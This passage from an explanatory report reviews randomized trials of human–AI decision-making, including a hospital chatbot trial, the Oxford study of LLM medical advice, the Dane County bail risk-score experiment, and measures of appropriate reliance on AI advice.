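The trial recorded what doctors ordered, but not whether patients followed the chatbot's advice, for example by asking for a blood test. A doctor may have ordered a test because the patient asked for one, or because a patient with AI advice seemed more likely to complain if something went wrong. Of the surveyed users, 81% said they had told the doctor about the chatbot, so doctors could have reacted to its use as well as to its advice. Chen and colleagues think requests are the more likely explanation, since testing rose most among doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

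Doctors use "compliance" to mean following the doctor's orders, and the chatbot may have reduced it. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, people offered the chatbot were 4.1 percentage points less likely to say they intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice (interval 0.4 to 7.8). Only 11% of the offered group and 14% of the control group answered this survey, so the respondents in the two groups may have differed from the start. Hospital records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors had ordered. If the drop in compliance is real, it didn't come from following the chatbot, because a notice on its screen reminded users to follow their doctor's recommendations.

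### Changed treatment and better treatment

Fewer prescriptions could be an improvement in this hospital, because researchers have documented overprescribing in China for years, especially of antibiotics. Prescriptions for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine also fell more among doctors who had prescribed them heavily before the trial, and whose prescriptions were most likely to be unnecessary. But the chatbot was also cautious about ordinary medicines, and these data don't distinguish patients who went without a needed blood-pressure drug from those who avoided an unnecessary antibiotic.

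The extra tests are just as hard to judge. Some may have found illnesses that a nine-minute consultation would have missed, but others may have wasted money. Chatbots can order too many tests. In a study described by UNSW (2025), ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, made the right diagnosis in 77% of 384 simulated consultations about asthma and unstable angina but ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 92%. In the hospital trial, spending on tests rose by about as much as spending on medicines fell, although both estimates were imprecise, and total spending did not detectably change.

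The only measure close to health was whether patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks. Patients offered the chatbot came back slightly less often, but the interval for the difference includes zero. A lower rate could mean that patients had recovered, had no prescription to renew, or were unhappy with the visit and went elsewhere. In the survey, 83% of the offered group said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

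Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that patients were better or worse off overall. To find out, they could have asked independent doctors who didn't know which patients had been offered the chatbot to judge from a sample of records whether each prescription and test was necessary. They could also have phoned patients a month later to ask whether they had recovered.

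## Health scenarios: when an accurate AI does not make its users accurate

Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot improved patients' care, because nobody knew which tests and prescriptions the patients needed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave people written medical scenarios for which doctors had already agreed on the answers. Language models working alone nearly always named a condition that could explain the symptoms, but people who used the same models usually didn't.

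### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a GP, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each set of symptoms. Every scenario included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

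Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios as though they were at home with the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home. Participants chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant, giving 600 answers per group. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

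The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. This produced an AI-alone benchmark, which is the AI system's score on the same task with no human involved.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
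| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's figure for conditions comes from a published odds ratio. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The assisted participants were therefore significantly worse on this question, although the paper's abstract describes them only as no better than the control group. They were also less likely to name one of the more serious conditions.

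The arms were within about 2 percentage points of each other on choosing what to do. The margin of error for comparing any one model with the control group is nearly 6 points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Bean and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the results for naming a condition, but not those for choosing what to do.

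Participants' opinions of the models were a poor guide to how much the models had helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In the transcripts of their conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. So the models failed to mention a relevant condition in about a quarter of the cases where they could have, and participants left it out of their answers in at least half of the remaining cases.

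The first loss happened partly because participants didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made it harder for the model to suggest anything else.

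The models made mistakes too. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, the response focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended calling part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency line.

Two people with the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider painkillers, and told the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, so the first had left out an important symptom. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a doctor who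 heard those symptoms would have asked how the headache began, which GPT-4o didn't do.

The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

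These losses also changed which model looked best. Llama 3 scored highest at naming conditions when tested alone, and Command R+ was most likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation, but people using GPT-4o named the largest number of relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, someone choosing a model only by how it scored alone would have picked Llama 3 without any evidence that its users would do best.

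The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer lists were more likely to score, and a model asked for every relevant condition may name many more than a person does. The scenarios were also artificial. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts, whereas a participant had to find that detail in a page of text and think it worth typing. But participants were calm, had no pain to distract them and could reread their symptoms, which may have made the task easier than in a real illness.

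### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed it

To test whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

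This is unsurprising, because the examiner has already chosen the relevant facts, put them in medical language and written out the possible answers. An exam question tests whether the model can reason from those facts, but not whether it would have obtained them from a confused person or whether that person would have believed the answer.

Simulated patients did much better than the human participants. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, with instructions to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, and ran 300 conversations between it and the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

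The simulated patients also did well and badly on different scenarios from the humans. Where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing a course of action, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients also varied far too little. Real people reading the same scenario leave out different details, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

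### Beating the human and beating the better of the two

The Oxford trial allows a three-way comparison between people without the AI, the AI alone, and people using the AI. If their average scores are H, A and T, there are two different standards for success:

gain over the human = T − H

gain over the better of the two = T − max(H, A)

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first "human augmentation" and the second "synergy". Suppose a person alone gets 60% of cases right, an AI alone gets 90%, and the person gets 75% with the AI's help. The person has gained 15 points, but the pair does 15 points worse than the AI alone. A trial that never tested the AI alone would report only the gain.

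The relevant standard depends on the decision. If an AI could read scans by itself, a hospital would need to know whether adding a human reader makes the result worse. Someone ill at home can't hand the whole task to a chatbot, because it has only what they type. The Oxford benchmark shows how much the models could do with a complete description written by doctors. This helps identify where the process fails, but patients can't choose that option because they don't have such a description.

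Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone made the best-known attempt to apply both standards across many studies. Their 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, the combination beat both when the human was stronger (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

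Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), they reported on 1,955 results from 420 papers that had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
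| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

A g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The Oxford result is therefore unusual. People with AI often do worse than a strong AI alone, but they normally still do better than people without AI.

The second row of the table rests on much less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. If all three scores were truly equal and each came from 50 people or trials, this bias would produce a g of about −0.08 on average, which is too small to explain −0.35.

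Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to divide the work, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. The results also vary so much between experiments that we can infer little about any particular use from either average.

### What the control group may use

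Most people in the Oxford control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's, and some relied on what they already knew. The trial therefore compared chatbots with free, well-written medical information. That is the right comparison for someone in Britain deciding where to look up a symptom, but it doesn't show that the chatbots were useless to people who have nothing else to consult.

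*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* instead compared participants' judgments of how urgent a case was before and after they got help. With ChatGPT, their accuracy barely changed (54.8% before and 54.2% after). With Ada, an app that asks a series of questions about symptoms, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Even so, of the people who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice from Ada, only 37% switched to the right answer.

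If a control group may use any resource, it can also use AI, which hides some of the benefit if AI helps. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, which reports an online experiment in Argentina in late 2025. They asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and randomly assigned some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. They told the control group not to consult any outside source, but 31% left the page during the task.

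To find out who had used AI, the researchers saved a copy of each person's draft every minute. They found direct signs, such as emojis or pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and then added a large block of text at once, as people with the assistant often did. This method would miss anyone who read an answer on a phone and typed it in their own words, so the true share could be higher than 13%.

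Among participants with less education, 81% of those offered the assistant used it, while an estimated 11% of the control group used AI without permission. Access raised their scores by 1.24 standard deviations. As in the hospital trial, the effect of the offer is proportional to the gap in use between the two groups, which here was 70 percentage points. If nobody in the control group had used AI, the gap would have been 81 points and the effect 1.24 × 0.81 / 0.70, or about 1.43, assuming that those who used AI without permission gained as much from it as those who had permission. On that assumption, the control group's AI use reduced the measured effect by about a seventh.

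Rule-breaking can be much harder to measure when the work takes weeks. For an experiment at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, organisers assigned peer reviewers to different policies on using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that not all reviewers followed their policies, and that the researchers couldn't reliably measure how many did. The results therefore show the effect of assigning a policy rather than the effect of using AI.

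In the Oxford trial, a survey afterwards confirmed that the control group relied on language models much less than the other groups did, and on search engines much more. Any secret use of language models in the control group would have made the groups more alike, so it can't explain why the control group was better at naming conditions. If the models made people worse at this, secret use would have made the harm look smaller than it was.

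The same control group would be harder to keep free of AI today. In 2024, Google's AI-written summaries of search results were still uncommon in Britain. In a later randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans, described by the marketing news site PPC Land, these summaries appeared for about 41% of searches. A control group searching "as usual" would now often read advice from a language model without opening a chatbot. Many would also open one. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Researchers can ban AI from the control group to measure its full effect, or allow it and measure what a particular chatbot adds to people's normal habits. The results of the two designs will differ more as people use more AI in their normal habits.

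### Has the gap narrowed?

The three models tested in the Oxford study are far weaker than those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. No published trial appears to have used 2026 models to repeat the full comparison between the AI alone, people assisted by it and a control group.

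Much of the newer work tests the AI without any users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how urgently it advised people to seek care. A replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that scores from such tests depend partly on how the researchers ask the questions. Question format also affected the models in the Oxford trial, where the researchers asked the two questions separately because the models were worse at keeping to the multiple-choice format when they had to answer both at once.

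Google has run two large trials with real users, but neither had a control group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 American adults to take part. The control group used a plain chatbot, and the others used one designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People with the specialised version more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. The GPT-4o users in Oxford gave poor answers but were still keen to recommend language models, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of accuracy.

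The other trial offers the best evidence that the first loss can shrink. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot that discussed their own symptoms with them. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before suggesting a diagnosis. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five best guesses included the diagnosis a clinician gave the user. The versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. This comparison covers only the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis.

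Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's guesses, not what users believed afterwards, so their trial did not measure the second loss. In the Oxford trial, participants' final answers included a relevant condition at most half as often as the models had mentioned one. If a chatbot that interviewed users better had mentioned one every time and participants had still kept only half, they would have named a relevant condition in about 50% of cases. The control group, which mostly used search engines and the NHS website, came close to that in 2024.

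## Risk scores for a judge: randomising cases instead of people

In the Oxford trial, doctors had agreed on the answers in advance, so the researchers could mark every participant right or wrong. Bail decisions can't be marked this way, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, no one will ever know what that person would have done if released. Researchers can still learn a lot, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. For each case, the researchers randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation.

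### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge (formally a court commissioner) decides how the person can be released before trial. A signature bond lets them leave without paying if they promise to return to court, while cash bail requires them to deposit money before they can leave jail. The judge weighs the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted against the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a crime.

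The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a points formula based on age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, and it flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. Local rules then turn these scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the assignment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group because only the clerk knew which number came next.

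The most detailed analyses cover only the first hearing of each of 1,891 people from the first year. Staff calculated the scores for every case, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could compare the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations even where the judge hadn't seen them.

| Judge's decision and algorithm's recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
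|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, algorithm signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Compliance was therefore about 76%, but influence was only 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 9.5).

The score moved the judge's decisions in both directions, even though the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each arm. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 52% of cases with the score and 43% without. Where it recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 11% of cases with the score and 15% without.

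People's behaviour after the hearing differed little between the two arms. In the first year's data, 27% of people in the score arm and 28% in the other were arrested for a new crime, and the interval for the difference was about −5 to +3 points. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, in which the figures were 28% with the score and 27% without. The trial also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. The paper's claim that the score "simply had no effect" is stronger than a non-significant difference can support.

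Griffin and colleagues also give a good reason to expect any effect to be tiny. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the score changed the judge's decision in 6 of every 100 cases, and the decision affected the behaviour of 5% of those people, the outcome would change in about 3 cases in 1,000. A trial would need roughly 350,000 people in each arm to detect that reliably. The researchers also suspect that the score was poor at sorting people by risk, because those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones.

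### Estimating errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked instead whether the score helped the judge make correct decisions. The judge can err either by giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves (a false release) or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond (unnecessary bail).

Researchers can count false releases but not unnecessary bail, because someone who pays bail and behaves well may have done so because of the money at stake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company D'Amour advised, which had no repayment records for the applicants it had turned down.

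Randomisation offers a way round the problem. In this invented example, each arm has 100 cases.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved | 50 | 55 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 20 | 19 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 30 | 26 |

False releases fell by 1, from 20 to 19. To find the change in unnecessary bail, let T be the number of people in each arm who would behave on a signature bond. T is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both arms on average. The judge alone gave signature bonds to 50 of these people, so the other T − 50 got unnecessary bail. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 55, leaving T − 55 with unnecessary bail. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by 5, whatever T is. If T is 60, for example, it fell from 10 cases to 5. Total errors fell by 6, although the total in each arm is unknown.

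In general,

change in errors = change in false releases − change in correct releases

where a correct release is a signature bond for someone who behaves. A county that considers unnecessary bail twice as bad as a false release can multiply the last term by 2.

The counts published by Imai and colleagues allow the same calculation for new crimes. The judge made 211 false releases and 494 correct ones without the score, and 202 false releases and 503 correct ones with it. After adjusting for slightly different group sizes, the error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, with an interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data, adjusted for the characteristics of each case, and also found no significant change for any outcome. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the unadjusted figures are still compatible with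 a useful improvement.

The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not be true. Lawyers on both sides also saw the score, and a defence lawyer might have warned a client about it. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If the score led the judge to monitor more of the people on signature bonds, and monitoring kept them out of trouble, the improvement would look like the result of better decisions about whom to release.

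### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

No arm of the trial let the algorithm decide, but researchers can compare its recommendations with the decisions the judge made. In the invented example, suppose the algorithm recommends signature bonds for 60 people in each arm and cash bail for 40. The judge-alone arm breaks down like this:

| | Algorithm: signature bond (60) | Algorithm: cash bail (40) |
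|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond, behaved | 38 | 12 |
| Judge: signature bond, misbehaved | 12 | 8 |
| Judge: cash bail, unknown | 10 | 20 |

Where the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In 20 cases, the judge gave a signature bond and the algorithm would have set bail. The judge was wrong about the 8 people who misbehaved and the algorithm about the 12 who behaved, so the algorithm makes 4 more errors on these cases. In another 10 cases, only the judge set bail. If all 10 people would have behaved without it, the algorithm makes 10 fewer errors than the judge on these cases, and if all would have misbehaved, it makes 10 more. Overall, the algorithm makes somewhere between 6 fewer errors than the judge and 14 more. Collecting more cases wouldn't narrow this range, because we still wouldn't know how people given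 bail would have behaved without it.

The other arm can narrow the range. Suppose the judge with the score gave signature bonds to 54 of the 60 people for whom the algorithm recommended them, and 42 of those behaved. Since the two groups of 60 are alike on average, at least 42 in each would behave on a signature bond. The judge-alone arm shows that at least 12 would misbehave. That leaves 6 people in doubt instead of 10, so the range shrinks to between 6 fewer errors and 6 more.

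In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have set clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge. It would also have made significantly more total errors than the judge on violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false release. They found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 that clearly favoured the algorithm.

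The result for violent crime is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems. Only about 5% of people were later arrested for a violent crime, so by this measure nearly all bail is unnecessary. Giving everyone a signature bond would probably have scored better than both the judge and the algorithm. The algorithm recommended bail for 36% of people, while the unaided judge set it for 25%. The algorithm also recommends bail for people likely to miss court, which this measure counts as an error unless they are also arrested for a violent crime.

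The same method can test an algorithm that wasn't in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the formula's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and prompted it to choose between release and bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. But it had only those inputs, whereas the judge also had a police officer's account of the incident.

### Aiming advice at decisions it can improve

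The unaided judge already agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, so most of its recommendations gave the judge no reason to change the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model how advice changes decisions by considering what the person would do in each case if the algorithm recommended "no", recommended "yes" or made no recommendation.

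| Response | Advice is "no" | No advice | Advice is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | own choice | own choice | own choice |
| Comply | no | own choice | yes |
| Defy | yes | own choice | no |
| Change | opposite of own choice | own choice | opposite of own choice |

These responses resemble the hospital patients' possible responses to an offer, but they describe a case and not a person. A judge may comply in one hearing and ignore the advice in the next. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody defies or changes, so advice either moves a decision towards the recommendation or does nothing. The average result is then

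result without advice + gains where advice corrects a decision − losses where it spoils one

This assumes that people's own choices stay the same when an algorithm is present. A correct recommendation adds nothing if the person would have done the same anyway or ignores it, so the most accurate algorithm does not always give the most useful advice.

They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each player decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad. The player knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Players could see a chart of how job and personality together determined who was good.

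The "predictive" algorithm gave the advice most likely to be right for each personality type, which was to hire everyone except type A. The "complementary" algorithm left out the engineers, on the assumption that players would hire them anyway, and gave the best advice for the other applicants of each type. Its advice differed from the predictive algorithm's only for type E, which it advised against hiring. Most type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad, but the type included enough good engineers that hiring was the better advice for the type as a whole. Two "triage" versions gave no advice on types B and C.

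| Arm | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The complementary advice beat the predictive advice by 5.4 points (interval about 3.7 to 7.1), even though players rejected it more often. They mostly rejected it for engineers, where it was often wrong and their own judgement was better. Players with the complementary advice also beat the 76% that the best possible algorithm could score alone, making this one of the uncommon cases in which a person and an algorithm did better together than either did alone.

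The game made this much easier than a courtroom would. McLaughlin and Spiess knew which applicants were good and exactly what the players knew that the algorithm didn't, while the designer of a bail algorithm knows neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Dane County data for a rule about when to show the judge the score. The best rule showed the score only to warn about people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and would have cut errors about new crime by only about one percentage point.

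Correcting a decision also helps only if the decision affects what happens next. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) object in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what someone will do if released without bail, but not what they will do with bail. Some high-risk people would commit a crime either way, and bail might even make others more likely to. They propose judging recommendations by both outcomes, so that preventing a crime counts for more than setting bail that changes nothing. This requires stronger assumptions than counting errors does, because no one can observe both outcomes for the same person.

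*Triage Score* draws on a second trial, in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there were much harsher than the algorithm when they didn't see its score, setting cash bail against its advice in 53% of all cases. When they saw the score, the figure was 46%. This trial randomised defendants, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same arm, but the judges still saw some cases with the score and some without.

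### When earlier advice affects later decisions

A judge who has read a hundred printouts may have learned which criminal records earn a high score, and may apply that knowledge in cases without a printout. These control cases then no longer show what an unaided judge would do. This effect of earlier advice on later decisions made without it is called carry-over. Repeated advice can also lead people to accept later advice without thinking, or to get tired of it and stop reading.

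Imai and colleagues looked for such effects in Dane County and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases in responding to advice, and examined how these biases change a trial's estimate.

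Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects a researcher might want to measure. The simplest trial that can measure all four has two periods and randomly assigns judges to four groups. The accuracy figures here are invented.

| Group | First period | Second period | Accuracy in second period | Share of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no advice | no advice | 70% | 31% |
| Start | no advice | advice | 76% | 25% |
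| Always | advice | advice | 73% | 25% |
| Stop | advice | no advice | 66% | 18% |

- The **immediate effect** is what advice does the first time someone gets it: 76 − 70 = +6 points.
- The **habituation effect** is what earlier advice does to decisions made with advice: 73 − 76 = −3 points.
- The **global effect** compares having advice all along with never having it: 73 − 70 = +3 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
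- The **skilling effect** is what earlier advice does to decisions made without it: 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative number means that people have lost skill.

A court that only wants to know whether to adopt the algorithm needs only the global effect. The other effects help explain it. Here, new users benefit but later become careless, so the court might try retraining them or giving advice in fewer cases. If advice instead did harm at first and helped later, practice sessions before launch would make more sense.

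Randomising cases can give a badly wrong estimate of the global effect. Suppose these judges saw advice in a random half of their cases, and half the exposure had half the effect on them. They would be right in about 74.5% of cases with advice and 68% without. The estimated benefit would be 6.5 points, more than twice the true benefit of 3 points, partly because seeing advice in some cases had made the judges' decisions worse in the others.

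The error can also go the other way. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more willing to agree with the algorithm the more they see of it, and their unaided decisions don't change. In a long trial that randomises cases, the error in the estimated benefit is

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is how often the algorithm is right, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing with it. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. People in it see advice only half the time, so they never come to rely on this fairly good algorithm as much as they would if they always had it.

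### Randomising people, clusters or sequences

The simplest remedy is to randomise judges, so that some always see the score and others never do. For a given number of judges, this measures the global effect most precisely, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation or show whether any judge has lost skill. It also needs many judges, because with only ten, chance could easily put most of the strict ones in one arm. Randomising cases avoids this imbalance, as randomising appointments did with the hospital's doctors.

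Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising sequences, as in the four-group example. Their full version, the "stepped double wedge", has more periods, and in each one some people start and others stop. The shares in the table come from their formula for keeping the worst-case error small. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. A trial with ten periods has 20 sequences, so it needs at least 20 judges, and far more for a precise answer. Simulations where people grew more reliant on the algorithm tested when this design estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising cases. When the habit was strong, it took more than about 175 people, and when the habit was weak, more than about 3,700. The court would also have to track where each judge was in the sequence and show or hide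 the score accordingly.

If judges discuss the algorithm over lunch, even those who never see it may change how they decide. In hospitals, an algorithm that sends more patients to intensive care can leave fewer beds for other doctors' patients, which can change those doctors' decisions too. Researchers then need to randomise clusters, such as whole courthouses or hospitals. This requires even more participants. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, so a hundred judges in ten courthouses provide much less information than a hundred independent judges.

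Few researchers have studied these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 examined how the advice's effect changed with repeated use or lingered afterwards. Of all 274, 189 randomised people, 52 randomised decisions and 11 randomised clusters. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one of the two researchers checked the details it extracted. The framework covers algorithms that give a single recommendation and stay the same throughout the trial. A chatbot that adapts to its user would be harder to study, because both the person and the advice would change.

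## Clinicians given good and bad advice: measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose a doctor follows an AI's advice in 80 of 100 cases. That is good if the advice was right and alarming if it was mostly wrong, but the compliance rate is 80% either way. Researchers can score both the advice and what the doctor did with it by using written medical cases with agreed answers, like those in the Oxford trial.

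### Over-reliance and under-reliance

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | appropriate | under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | over-reliance | appropriate |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, calls this table the "traditional view". According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the table's main weakness is that it leaves out how people perform without the advice. If a doctor has already settled on the wrong diagnosis and the AI then suggests the same one, the table counts this as over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change the diagnosis.

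Most researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice. They then look only at cases where either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the possible outcomes:

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | incorrect self-reliance | correct AI reliance |
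| Right | Wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |

Two standard measures follow from this table, one for each row:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance means much without the other. Someone who always switches to the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores 0 and 1. Someone who switches at random 70% of the time scores about 0.7 and 0.3. In all these cases the two scores add up to about 1, so a total clearly above 1 is evidence that the person can tell when to switch. They may have spotted the AI's mistakes, or they may just know when their own first answer was a guess.

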